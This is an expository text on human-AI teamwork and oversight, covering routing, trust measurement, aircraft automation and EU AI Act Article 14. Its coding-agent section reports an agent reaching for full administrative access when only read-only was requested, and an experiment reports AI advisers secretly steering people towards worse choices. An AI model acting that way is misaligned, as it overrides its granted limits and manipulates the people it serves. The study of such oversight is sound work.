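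That figure is correct only if her errors are independent of the model's. If she saw the same image, and the model had already extracted all the useful information in it, her agreement adds nothing and the right figure is still 80 per cent. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that the formula goes wrong in this situation, and they tested for the effect in 28,997 classifications of photographs by 145 people. They varied how closely a model's confidence matched its accuracy, and the closest match never produced the best combined predictions. In a second experiment, a simulated expert had only the patient's age and sex and the position of the lesion, while the model had only the image. In that case, matching the model's confidence more closely to its accuracy did improve the combined predictions.

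Routing avoids merging altogether. If all errors cost the same, the best rule is to send a case to the person when her chance of being right on it exceeds the model's top confidence, meaning the probability of the model's likeliest answer. In symbols, the case x goes to the person if

P(person is right | x) > max over y of P(y | x)

where y stands for the possible answers. The rule assumes that the model's probabilities are accurate and that someone can estimate the person's chance of being right from x, which is the information the computer has.

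The person is often valuable because she has information the computer lacks, but the router can't take that information into account. In an invented example, two patients have identical records, and the AI is 85 per cent confident in its top answer for each. Their doctor has treated the first man for years and would be right about him 95 per cent of the time. She has never met the second and would be right about him 65 per cent of the time. The router has only the records, and the doctor averages 80 per cent on patients with those records, so it sends both men to the AI. Sending the first man to the doctor instead would have raised the expected accuracy across the pair from 85 to 90 per cent.

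More data of the same kind would not help, because the records don't show which patient she knows. Nalisnick and colleagues show that the loss disappears only if the hidden information never changes whether her answer or the machine's is likely to be better. Even without hidden information, the router needs a more detailed model of her as her expertise grows more specialised, until that model contains so much of what she knows that it could nearly replace her. Combining her answer with the machine's handles hidden knowledge better, because her answer reflects some of it, but then she has to answer every case. A hospital could also let doctors claim cases from the router, which would work to the extent that they can tell when their extra knowledge gives them an advantage.

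### Routing 1,000 cases

The gain from routing cases between a person and an AI system depends heavily on how well the router separates easy cases from hard ones. In an invented example, the AI system is right on 95 per cent of 800 easy cases and 70 per cent of 200 hard ones, while the person is right on 85 per cent of both.

| Arrangement | Correct answers | Cases the person handles |
|---|---|---|
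| Person alone | 850 (85%) | 1,000 |
| AI alone | 900 (90%) | 0 |
| Perfect routing | 930 (93%) | 200 |
| Router that missorts a quarter of each group | 902.5 (90.25%) | 350 |

Perfect routing adds 30 correct answers to the AI's 900. The imperfect router loses 20 of those by sending 200 easy cases to the person, and another 7.5 by leaving 50 hard ones with the AI. The person therefore handles 350 cases for a gain of only two or three correct answers. If the router missorted more than about 27 per cent of each group, the organisation would get more correct answers by leaving everything to the AI. Most of the loss comes from the easy cases because there are more of them, so the designer should first make sure that those stay with the AI.

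The example also assumes that the person stays 85 per cent accurate when nearly everything she sees is hard. *AI in the Workplace* (Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian, 2026) describes research by Waardenburg on an organisation that automated its simple customer service tasks. Employees found more meaning in the emotional support that remained, but they missed the "take-a-breather" tasks and felt the "psychological heaviness" of the rest. If an unbroken run of hard cases lowered the person's accuracy on them to 70 per cent, even perfect routing would do no better than the AI alone.

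### Does the team beat its better member?

Suppose the person in the example works with the AI's advice and gets 88 per cent of the cases right. That is three points better than she does alone, an improvement researchers call augmentation. But the AI alone would have scored 90 per cent, so the team lacks complementarity, or synergy, which requires beating both the person alone and the AI alone. Many favourable reports about AI assistance concern only augmentation.

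*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) summarises a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, which pooled 370 measured effects from 106 experiments. The meta-analysis found that human-AI teams did better than people alone but significantly worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Teaming helped more when the people were better than the AI to begin with, and adding a person often made the result worse when the AI was already better.

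Most of those experiments used older, non-generative systems. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pools experiments on generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the figures. Its release of 26 October 2026 covers 1,955 effects from 420 papers, very few of which were in the 2024 analysis. Effects are given in Hedges' g, which measures a difference in standard deviations. Teams outperformed people working alone by 0.53 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61), compared with 0.64 in 2024. Better models have not closed the gap between teams and the better of the person or the AI working alone, which was 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52), compared with 0.23 in 2024.

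Only 54 of the 451 experiments had also tested the AI alone, so the second figure rests on much less data than the first. Leaving out eight outliers reduces the shortfall to 0.20. Results varied enormously between experiments, so the average poorly predicts the result in any particular workplace. The AI agents may also have made mistakes in gathering the data. Vaccaro and colleagues checked samples of 30 papers at each step. A second AI system agreed with the first on 83 per cent of decisions about which papers to include after full-text reading, and the disagreements were over papers whose full text the second system could not open.

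In the new data, AI helped people much more where the AI was the stronger of the two. This is compatible with the 2024 finding because the comparisons differ. In the same experiment, a person can improve on her own score by following a stronger AI and still pull the team below the AI's score by wrongly overruling it.

Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results, on both augmentation and synergy, when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This supports dividing the work instead of having both judge everything, but it is only a correlation. Experimenters may divide the work in tasks that suit teaming anyway. Vaccaro and colleagues tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests, and they treat the result as an idea for further experiments.

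### When both rely on the same evidence

A person can make the same mistake as the combination formula. If she and the AI both rely on the same textbook derivation, its agreement with her is weak evidence that she is right, but she may treat it as an independent second opinion. Economists call this correlation neglect. Kong, Lyu and colleagues built a model in November 2026 to work out when correlation neglect makes a team perform worse (*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*).

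In the model, a question has two possible answers, and each party holds a set of cues about which is right. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. Each party's evidence is a log-likelihood ratio: the logarithm of how much more probable its cues are under one answer than under the other. A positive total favours the first answer. The more informative a party's cues, the higher its capability, τ, and a party working alone is right with probability Φ(√(τ/2)), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. A person who ignores the overlap completely decides by the sign of

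her evidence + β × the AI's evidence

where β is her trust, the weight she puts on the AI. A perfectly rational person would adjust both weights for the overlap, and her team would never do worse than either member.

With correlation neglect, the team may do best, or either the person or the AI may do better alone. At full trust (β = 1) and an overlap of 0.5, the team is best until the AI's capability reaches about 1.62 times the person's. Beyond that, the AI does better alone. At an overlap of 0.9, the team is best only while the AI has between 0.8 and 1.07 times her capability. An AI below that range makes her less accurate, because it mostly repeats what she already knows and she counts that information twice.

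The harm in that last case is small, however. By Kong and colleagues' formulas, a person who is right 85 per cent of the time alone falls to about 84 per cent when helped by an AI with half her capability (77 per cent accurate alone) and an overlap of 0.9. Such harm becomes possible once the overlap exceeds 1 − β/2, so a person who trusts the AI less has some protection against it. However, she also makes less use of a strong AI, so the AI alone outperforms the team sooner.

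Kong and colleagues tested the model on ChatBench, a dataset in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. They analysed 2,199 answers from 315 workers, who answered first alone and then with help from GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. With help, the workers' accuracy rose from 61 to 82 per cent. Workers with GPT-4o scored 85.1 per cent, below the 88.4 per cent GPT-4o scored alone. Workers with Llama scored 79.5 per cent and Llama alone scored 78.7, a difference too small to show which did better.

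The clearest finding in these data was undertrust. Workers gave the AI's evidence about 28 per cent of the weight that a rational person would. When they and GPT-4o disagreed, they followed it 70 per cent of the time, while a simulated rule that picked the likelier answer followed it 92 per cent of the time and gained 2.6 points. The same kind of rule lost 1.4 points with Llama. Unlike the rule, workers could read Llama's reasoning and sometimes see that it was wrong. Double counting was a smaller problem. The estimated overlap was only 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama, and near zero in moral reasoning, so workers had little to count twice. Kong and colleagues could rule out that workers ignored the overlap completely, but could not estimate how much they ignored it.

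*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) extends the original ChatBench results and reaches a different conclusion about the same model. It finds that people with GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o alone, after adjusting for question difficulty and for people's ability, both alone and with AI. Kong and colleagues kept only cases in which the worker answered first and the AI recommended a definite option, which excludes much of what people do in a conversation. Because the two analyses disagree about one model and a set of quiz questions, an employer cannot settle from the literature whether its own workers with AI would outperform the AI alone.

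The model can still help a designer decide how to use an AI. Kong and colleagues recommend withholding the AI's answer when the AI is too weak, offering it when the AI is in the middle range, and automating the task when the AI is strong enough. They warn against applying their estimates to medicine or hiring. They also suggest training AI systems to supply what people tend to miss. An AI that finds a test result a doctor overlooked may help her more than a slightly more accurate system that reasons from the results she has already read.

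### What workers want to keep

People care about more than accuracy when they divide their work with AI. Shao and colleagues asked workers about 844 tasks in 104 American occupations. The workers most often wanted an equal partnership with AI, and for nearly half the tasks they wanted more human involvement than experts thought technically necessary.

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) extended the question beyond paid work with a survey of 289 American adults who had used AI, covering 45 tasks in nine areas of life. Respondents were more willing to hand over communication and travel than mental health, physical health or professional tasks. Those who trusted the agent, had used AI for the task before or expected to save money wanted more automation, while those who feared losing fulfilment wanted less. Privacy worries did not predict how much automation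 people wanted once the analysis controlled for the other factors. Many respondents described, in their own words, an arrangement in which the AI did much of the work and they kept the final say. The four functions of Parasuraman and colleagues describe this arrangement better than a single scale does, because it combines high automation of action with low automation of decisions.

Employers may find it easiest to automate the parts of work that people enjoy. In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) surveyed 202 workers on 171 tasks and used language models to extend the ratings to 10,131 tasks. The tasks most exposed to AI, meaning those that current or near-term systems could do or greatly speed up, scored higher on creativity, happiness and freedom. Less exposed tasks involved more personal contact. The exposure measure came from patents, so it indicates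 what companies could automate, not what they have automated. Ranjit and colleagues also asked 197 developers what AI systems for these tasks should be like. The developers emphasised politeness, strictness and imagination, whereas workers wanted systems that were straightforward, tolerant and practical.

Whether a division of work is good also depends on the job. In early 2024, Ghosh and colleagues interviewed 24 people, who were imagining future AI systems rather than describing ones they had. Those in IT and healthcare expected better hours but feared that others would think the AI did most of their work. Restaurant and bar staff didn't expect their hours to improve, but thought that working with AI would raise their standing.

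### Who sets the level

Feng and colleagues wrote their five levels for developers, and surveys ask workers what they would choose, but in many workplaces neither developers nor workers decide. For *From Tool to Agent* (2026), Lee, Lee and Mutlu interviewed 16 American workers about AI systems already in use. They point out that the person working with a system may not have chosen its level, may not benefit from it and may still have to answer for the results.

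Lee and colleagues describe three roles for the AI. For doctors it was an assistant that flagged findings and left the final call to them. In banks it was an arbiter, approving or refusing loans while staff explained its decisions to customers. For some shift workers and managers it was in effect the manager, because it directed their work or everyone expected them to follow its recommendation. They call the resulting problem "accountability-authority asymmetry", in which a worker remains responsible for an outcome that the machine now decides. Sixteen interviews cannot show how common this is, but they do show why it isn't enough to ask how much to automate. The support people need also depends on the AI's role. A loan officer who can't change a refusal needs reasons and alternatives to offer the customer, while a doctor who can overrule the software needs help checking it.

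### When preference and performance disagree

When a worker wants to keep a task that the AI does better, her employer should first find out why. If she believes she is more accurate, a trial can test that, provided it scores her alone, the AI alone and the two together on the same cases. If she knows things the AI doesn't, the trial has to use real cases from her own work, because standard test cases would remove her advantage.

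If she wants the task because she enjoys it, learns from it or thinks a person should answer for it, an accuracy score cannot show that she is wrong. The employer can still estimate how many extra errors her preference would cause. In the 1,000-case example, each easy case that she keeps from the AI adds a tenth of an error on average, so keeping 100 of them would lower the accuracy of perfect routing from 93 to 92 per cent. If the errors are misfiled documents that she will later correct herself, the harm is small and she should generally have her way. But wrong doses harm patients, so a hospital would need a reason for letting her keep the cases that also serves patients, such as keeping enough pharmacists in practice to take over when the software fails.

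Dividing a task by function often reduces disagreement over who should do it. A pharmacist who objects to automatic dosing may be glad to let software collect the test results and, once she has chosen the dose, enter the order. People may also want to hand over a tedious check that they do better than the machine. The employer then has good reason to keep them on it, and an obligation to make the work bearable, for instance by rotating it among staff and mixing in easier tasks.

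Both the model's ability and people's willingness to delegate can change. A new model can outperform a person who did better than the old one, and Wheeler and colleagues found that people who had already used AI for a task were more willing to delegate that task to it. An employer that divides the work based on one trial should therefore repeat the trial whenever the model changes, and ask workers again what they are willing to delegate after they have used it.

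## Giving the operator working authority over the machine

An organisation can leave a decision with its operator but give her no practical way to make it. She may not see what the machine is doing or may have too little time to object. A stop button helps only if she knows when to press it, and stopping can also cause harm. An aircraft cannot simply stop in flight, and an AI agent that halts halfway through moving a company's customer records may leave some in the old system and some in the new.

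In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat oversight as effective when it reduces risk, and they set four conditions for it. The overseer needs the power to change what the system does or what results from it, enough knowledge to choose well, enough self-control to carry out the choice, and the intention to do the job properly. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for controls that only appear to give this power. Their examples include a broken stop button and a workplace that ignores the overseer's actions by default.

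On their account, power, knowledge and self-control together make a person morally responsible for an outcome. An employer therefore can't make an operator responsible just by naming her as the overseer. The operator's intentions also depend partly on the employer. If she has to file a report every time she overrules the system, she may let a doubtful output pass. A recruiter who must both invite the best candidates and check the hiring software for unfairness may find that the two duties conflict.

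### Observability, predictability and directability

Matthew Johnson and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, worked out how to turn power and knowledge into features of an interface. Their method starts with a list of the steps in a job. For each step, the designers ask who can do it and who could help, then work out what the person and the machine need from each other for that help to be possible. The needs fall under three headings, illustrated here with an invented AI agent that reorganises a company's shared files:

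- **Observability:** the operator can see the relevant parts of the machine's status and of what it knows. Her screen shows which folder the agent is working on, what it has moved and which files it could not open.
- **Predictability:** she can anticipate its actions well enough to plan around them. The agent lists its intended moves before it starts and announces any change to the list.
- **Directability:** she can change what it does while the work continues. She drags the contracts folder out of the plan, and the agent carries on with the rest.

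Johnson's team used the method in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a 2013 competition run by the American defence research agency DARPA, in which people operated simulated disaster-response robots. The team came first out of 26. One win isn't enough to separate the effect of the method from the skill of the people who used it, but it shows that designers can build a working system this way.

More information does not always make a system more observable. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out that agents produce reasoning, plans and tool calls faster than a person can read them, and that an agent's account of its work can differ from what it did. A short list of changed files from the system's log may help an operator more than pages of the agent's explanation.

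### Delegation by plays

An operator who directed the machine's every step would have little time for anything else. Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman (2007) proposed that she delegate by calling a "play" that everyone has already learned, as the captain of a sports team does. A play is a named plan with a known goal, a set of steps and limits on how the machine may fill in the details. The operator can call it as it stands, add constraints or specify some of the steps herself.

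Suppose an accountant can tell an AI agent to "close the month", which means collecting the invoices, matching them to payments, listing the discrepancies and drafting a summary. She could add the constraint "don't contact clients" and match foreign payments herself. She decides how much to delegate each time, so the level of automation can change from month to month without a redesign.

Miller and Parasuraman argued that when a machine becomes able to do more, either the operator manages the added ability, which raises her workload, or the machine does, which makes its behaviour harder for her to predict. Plays let her choose between more work and less predictability according to how busy she is. In experiments with RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag between teams of robots, people generally did better when they could combine plays with direct control of single robots than when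 they had only one of the two.

Plays work only for situations that someone has foreseen. An operator facing an unfamiliar problem needs the lower-level controls and enough knowledge of the play to recognise that it no longer fits.

### Approval, veto and review

No matter how the operator delegates, she has to decide when to check the machine's actions. She can approve each one before it happens, veto it during a delay, or review it afterwards.

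| Check | When it works | Cost in attention | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Approval before action** | Actions are rare, serious or impossible to undo, and the operator knows enough to judge them | An interruption for every action, while the work waits | Requests become so frequent that she approves them by habit |
| **Veto within a time window** | Waiting indefinitely would do harm, most actions are right, and someone is watching | Constant readiness, even when nothing is wrong | The window closes before she has noticed, understood and responded |
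| **Review afterwards** | Actions are easy to reverse and errors show up in the results | Least per action, because she can check related actions together | The harm is already done, or nobody carries out the review |

A veto can give an operator less control than it appears to, because the system acts unless she objects in time. If an agent shows each outgoing email for 30 seconds before sending it, a user who glances at the screen once every ten minutes will see about one email in 20 before it is sent. Sterz and colleagues note that an overseer who has only a split second to override a system loses the causal power that oversight requires.

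One job can use all three checks. The file agent could move documents freely and show the operator all the moves at the end, which Mitchell and colleagues call batch review. It could hold messages to colleagues for an hour in case she objects, and ask before permanently deleting anything. Which check to use depends mainly on whether she can undo the action and will be there to see it.

### Approval fatigue in coding agents

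When coding agents need approval before they act, giving it can become routine. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, originally asked by default before writing any file or running any command, according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of these prompts, and a later count in the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97 per cent.

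A high approval rate does not prove that people have stopped reading, because if 97 per cent of commands are harmless, a perfectly careful user will approve 97 per cent of all commands. Planted errors, like those in the pharmacists' practice queue, can show whether people are still reading. Anthropic used them in a study with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. They stopped about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. This decline in attention when a person is asked to approve many machine actions is called approval fatigue.

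Anthropic ran the same commands through "auto mode", in which a separate AI classifier checks each action and blocks those it flags as dangerous. The classifier blocked 937, or 89 per cent. The testers caught only six that it missed, so the two checks together would have stopped 943 and let 110 through. Adding a tired reviewer to the classifier would have raised the share stopped by just over half a percentage point.

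Fatigue is easy to understand given how long careful review takes. If an agent sends *n* prompts an hour and each takes *t* seconds to check properly, review uses *n* × *t* / 3,600 of the hour. Anthropic says developers face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day. In a hypothetical example, a developer gets 200 prompts from one agent over eight hours, or 25 an hour. At 40 seconds each, she spends about 17 minutes of every hour on review, not counting the time she needs to get back into her own work. If she runs four such agents, she gets 100 prompts an hour, which would take 67 minutes to check properly, so she has to skim. If she can spare ten minutes an hour, she can check 15 prompts properly, and the other 85 need a different safeguard.

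By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had already written rules that let some commands run without a permission prompt, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Because so many users bypassed the prompts, the strict default left many people with less protection than a looser one might have.

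Anthropic responded by moving most approvals from the user to the classifier. It previewed this feature, auto mode, in March 2026 and made it the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August. In October it announced that it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it returns to manual approval. In one case inside the company, an employee asked for read-only access to billing data, and the classifier caught the agent trying to use a role with full administrative control.

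These figures come from a company with a product to sell, and its testers worked in a test environment where a wrong approval had no consequences for them. Developers may be more careful with their own code. Among the real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so differences in their work could explain part of the gap. Anthropic still recommends that people review actions themselves when the agent makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

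Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, treating them very differently from single commands. They may have rejected plans as much for taste as for safety, so the figure does not show that they would catch a dangerous one. It does suggest that people exercise more judgement when a question is about the direction of the work, which they understand, and comes rarely enough to get their attention. With plays, too, the operator decides the direction of the work.

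### Two aircraft systems that override the pilot

Machines sometimes have to act without approval because the operator is unconscious or has no time to respond. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) entered service on American F-16 fighters in 2014 to protect pilots who black out under high g-forces or lose track of the ground. It continuously compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain and calculates whether a standard recovery, rolling upright and pulling up hard, would still clear the ground. It takes over only at the last moment, after an alert pilot would normally have pulled up. Marks on the pilot's display move together as that moment approaches, and the pilot can override the recovery.

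The engineers behind Auto GCAS, an automatic ground collision avoidance system, ranked their requirements by priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. In May 2016 a student pilot blacked out over Arizona, and his F-16 dived towards the desert while his instructor called on him to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft up. By the early 2020s the system had saved at least ten pilots.

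Boeing's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was software on the 737 MAX airliner. The aircraft's larger engines tended to push its nose up in some steep manoeuvres, and MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. It relied on one sensor measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, although the aircraft had two. If the pilots corrected the movement with their trim switches and the sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down again after five seconds.

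On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor reading activated MCAS on Lion Air flight 610. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The crew could have stopped it with a pair of switches that cut power to the stabiliser motor, which a different crew had used the previous evening to survive the same fault on the same aircraft. But the crew of flight 610 had to identify the problem amid several other warnings, without knowing that the system existed.

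After the crash, Boeing and the US regulator told pilots which procedure to follow. In March 2019 the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 used the cut-off switches, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the stabiliser by hand. Power to the motor later came back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and 157 people died. Pilots therefore needed to know about the system, but they also needed the physical means to recover, which this crew lacked.

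Both systems moved the aircraft without the pilot's approval, so the level of automation does not distinguish them. Auto GCAS acts in rare situations where the pilot's wishes are hardly in doubt, because pilots almost never intend to fly into the ground. Pilots know about the system, can tell when it is about to act and can override it. MCAS could act repeatedly during ordinary flight, using data the crew could not inspect and with enough force to overcome their corrections. Its errors were also more dangerous, because a needless MCAS command pushed the aircraft towards the ground, while a needless Auto GCAS recovery usually takes it away from danger.

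Boeing's redesign, which the US regulator approved in November 2020, addressed several of these faults. MCAS now compares both sensors, acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and cannot push harder than the pilots can counter by pulling on the control column.

### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and diplomats began using the phrase "meaningful human control" in debates about autonomous weapons, to argue that having a person press a button was not enough. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) gave it a philosophical definition with two conditions. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings. Under the tracing condition, its actions must be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what the system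 can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects.

A system can track human reasons without a person approving each action. Auto GCAS tracks the pilot's reason for staying clear of the ground even while the pilot is unconscious. MCAS did badly on tracking because it followed a false reading against every relevant human reason. It also did badly on tracing, because the pilots who had to correct it did not understand it, and the engineers who did had assumed that pilots would respond quickly and correctly.

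Neither condition gives a designer much to build from. Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023) therefore proposed four properties that a development team could work towards:

- The team states the moral and practical limits of the situations in which the system may operate, and keeps it within them.
- People and the system have compatible pictures of the task, of each other and of their surroundings.
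- Each person's responsibility matches that person's ability and authority to control the system.
- Explicit links connect the system's actions to the decisions of people who know that they are responsible.

The third property would rule out the arrangement in some banks, where staff answer to customers for refusals that software has made. The first is harder to apply, because people disagree about moral limits. A system that tracks an employer's reasons may not respond to its operator's, and the definition does not settle whose should prevail. Tracing can also become a formality if an organisation just writes a name on a form, so an auditor would need to check whether that person understood the system and could have changed the outcome.

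### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act turns human oversight into a legal duty for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as many of those used in hiring. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the risk, the context and the system's level of autonomy, and the overseers must, "as appropriate and proportionate", be able to:

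- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it in a safe state

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

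The high-risk rules, including Article 14, do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Article 14 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including employment, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems already in use before those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

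The delay was partly due to late technical standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, European standards bodies had by then published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. Companies therefore have a duty to make oversight effective but no agreed European standard for showing that they have. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) warns that traditional compliance tests cannot easily check this duty. An inspector can check that a stop button exists far more easily than whether a tired employee will recognise when to use it.

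### Does a duty of oversight legitimise bad systems?

Ben Green, a public policy professor at the University of Michigan, thinks such rules can do harm. He examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, which people mostly cannot do. People follow wrong advice, overrule good advice, and do not reliably improve with training or explanations. Green argues that the policies therefore give faulty and controversial algorithms undeserved legitimacy. An agency can answer criticism of its software by pointing to the person who checks it, even if that person catches very few errors.

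Working conditions also make algorithms harder to oversee. In 2025 Green told the *Financial Times* that overseers of algorithms such as Gmail's spam protection "are on a tight schedule" with many cases to review, as quoted in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025). He would shift the burden to institutions, requiring them to show evidence that people can oversee a system before relying on them to do so.

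Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed. Human operators have caught errors by automated systems, and some ways of dividing the work improve decisions. In one of these, the machine produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the system uses it. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. On some tasks, people who chose from these sets made more accurate decisions. Sterz and colleagues conclude that the law needs a clear account of when oversight works, which they try to provide with their four conditions.

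Defenders of Article 14 can add that a system breaks the rule if people cannot oversee it "effectively". That is a good answer to Green only if regulators test whether oversight is effective. Under the text, overseers must be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, but someone can be aware of the bias and still give in to it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, sets a more demanding standard, under which oversight is effective when it reduces the frequency and severity of harm, including harm that the overseers' own interventions cause. The framework also allows an organisation to spread oversight across several people and levels of management, so that safety need not depend on one person.

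Anthropic's results support Green's doubts about people who approve a stream of routine actions, but they are weak evidence about a doctor who has time to examine one unusual case. Planting errors in their normal work could test both kinds of overseer. If the overseers caught 14 per cent, as Anthropic's testers did, the provider would struggle to argue that people could oversee the system effectively, even if it gave them many controls.

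## Measuring trust, reliance and the AI's influence on decisions

Anthropic's test with planted commands measured what people did, but not what they thought. A tester who approved a dangerous command may have trusted the agent or may have been too tired to read it, and a warning about the agent's weaknesses would help only in the first case.

To find out whether someone's trust is calibrated, an employer has to compare how well the system does on each kind of case with how much the person trusts it on those cases. The most direct way to measure that trust is to ask the person, before they learn the outcome, how likely each answer is to be right. For example, an operator who knew that the cargo software did poorly on incomplete manifests would give much lower estimates for those than for standard ones.

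Asking users about every case is slow and may make them think harder than they normally would. Most researchers therefore give users a questionnaire at the end of a session or watch what they do with the system's advice. Some also estimate trust from physiological signals such as heart rate.

### Asking people how much they trust a system

The best-known trust questionnaire comes from Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury (2000). They asked people how closely various words related to trust and distrust, grouped the words statistically and wrote 12 statements based on the groups. Respondents rate each statement from 1 to 7. Five statements express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive", and seven express trust, such as "The system is reliable". Researchers often reverse the distrust ratings and average all 12 into one score.

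Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues tested this questionnaire and a newer one on 1,485 people, who watched trustworthy and untrustworthy versions of a self-driving car and a chatbot. The newer questionnaire performed well, but they recommended improving the one from 2000. They also found that trust and distrust are separate attitudes that one person can hold at once. A pilot may trust an autopilot in calm weather and distrust it in a storm. Averaging her trust and distrust scores would make her look indifferent, so it is safer to report them separately.

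Twelve statements are also too many for someone who has to answer every few minutes. Melanie McGrath and colleagues (2025) confirmed that the full questionnaire works for AI systems and cut it to three statements. Scores on the short version changed when the researchers made a system more or less trustworthy, and the scores predicted whether people intended to rely on the system.

A questionnaire score alone cannot show that trust is calibrated, because nobody can say whether 5.5 out of 7 is too high for a system that is right 86 per cent of the time. Questionnaires are more useful for comparisons. If a hospital installs a less accurate version of its order checker and the pharmacists' scores stay the same, their trust has not changed with the system's trustworthiness.

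Intentions and attitudes also predict behaviour only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who scored higher on a trust questionnaire were more likely to follow the AI's advice, but the correlation was only 0.425, so the scores accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in how often people followed it. People who used the underlying evidence tended to score lower, and one explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

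People may also approve of a system that steers them towards worse choices. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about decisions such as which fitness tracker to buy. One adviser was neutral. The other two had hidden instructions to promote a worse option, and one of them also used established persuasion techniques. In the financial decisions, these two shifted people's preferences towards the worse option by up to 38 percentage points. Yet 86.8 per cent of participants called one of them helpful and 78.9 per cent the other, compared with 97.5 per cent for the neutral adviser. An employer who saw only an approval rate of 79 or 87 per cent would probably have kept the product.

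### Watching what people do with advice

Researchers have three simple measures of behaviour. Agreement is the share of final answers that match the AI's. Switching is the share of answers that a person changes after seeing the advice. For numerical estimates, researchers calculate the weight of advice:

(final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

Suppose a warehouse manager expects 400 orders, the AI predicts 500, and she settles on 450. She has moved halfway to the AI's prediction, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted it.

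These measures diverge from questionnaires partly because people rely on systems for reasons other than trust, such as a heavy workload. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) summarises research showing that people sometimes accept advice despite reservations about its source. People can also agree with a system without relying on it, as when a doctor reaches the same diagnosis as the software before looking at the screen. Finally, a questionnaire measures one overall attitude, whereas people decide whether to follow advice case by case.

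Behavioural measures such as agreement, switching and weight of advice do not account for whether the advice was good, so a person can score highly by sensibly following an excellent system or by carelessly following a poor one. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that compared people's behaviour with the correct answers. They conclude that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on a system appropriately, and that researchers have not agreed on how to measure appropriate reliance.

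### Two reliance ratios

Ten of those 22 experiments used an approach from Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. The person answers first, sees the AI's answer and may then change her own. Schemmer and colleagues look only at cases in which one of the two was right and the other wrong, and calculate two ratios:

- **Relative AI reliance:** among cases where the person starts wrong and the AI is right, the share she corrects by adopting its answer.
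- **Relative self-reliance:** among cases where the person starts right and the AI is wrong, the share in which she keeps her own answer.

A low value for the first ratio indicates underreliance, and a low value for the second indicates overreliance. Someone who could always tell whether they or the AI was right would score 1 on both.

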